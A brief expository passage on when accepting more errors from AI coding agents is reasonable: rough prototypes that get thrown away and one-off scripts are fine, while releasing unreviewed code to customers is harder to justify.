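**Accepting more errors** makes sense when they do little harm and somebody will notice them. An engineer who wants to compare five designs for a settings page can let five agents build rough versions overnight and throw four away. Nobody needs to read the code of the rejected versions, and a broken button in one of them hardly matters. More errors are also acceptable in a script that someone runs once and whose result they can easily check. They are harder to justify if the company releases the winning design, because its customers will then depend on code that nobody has reviewed.
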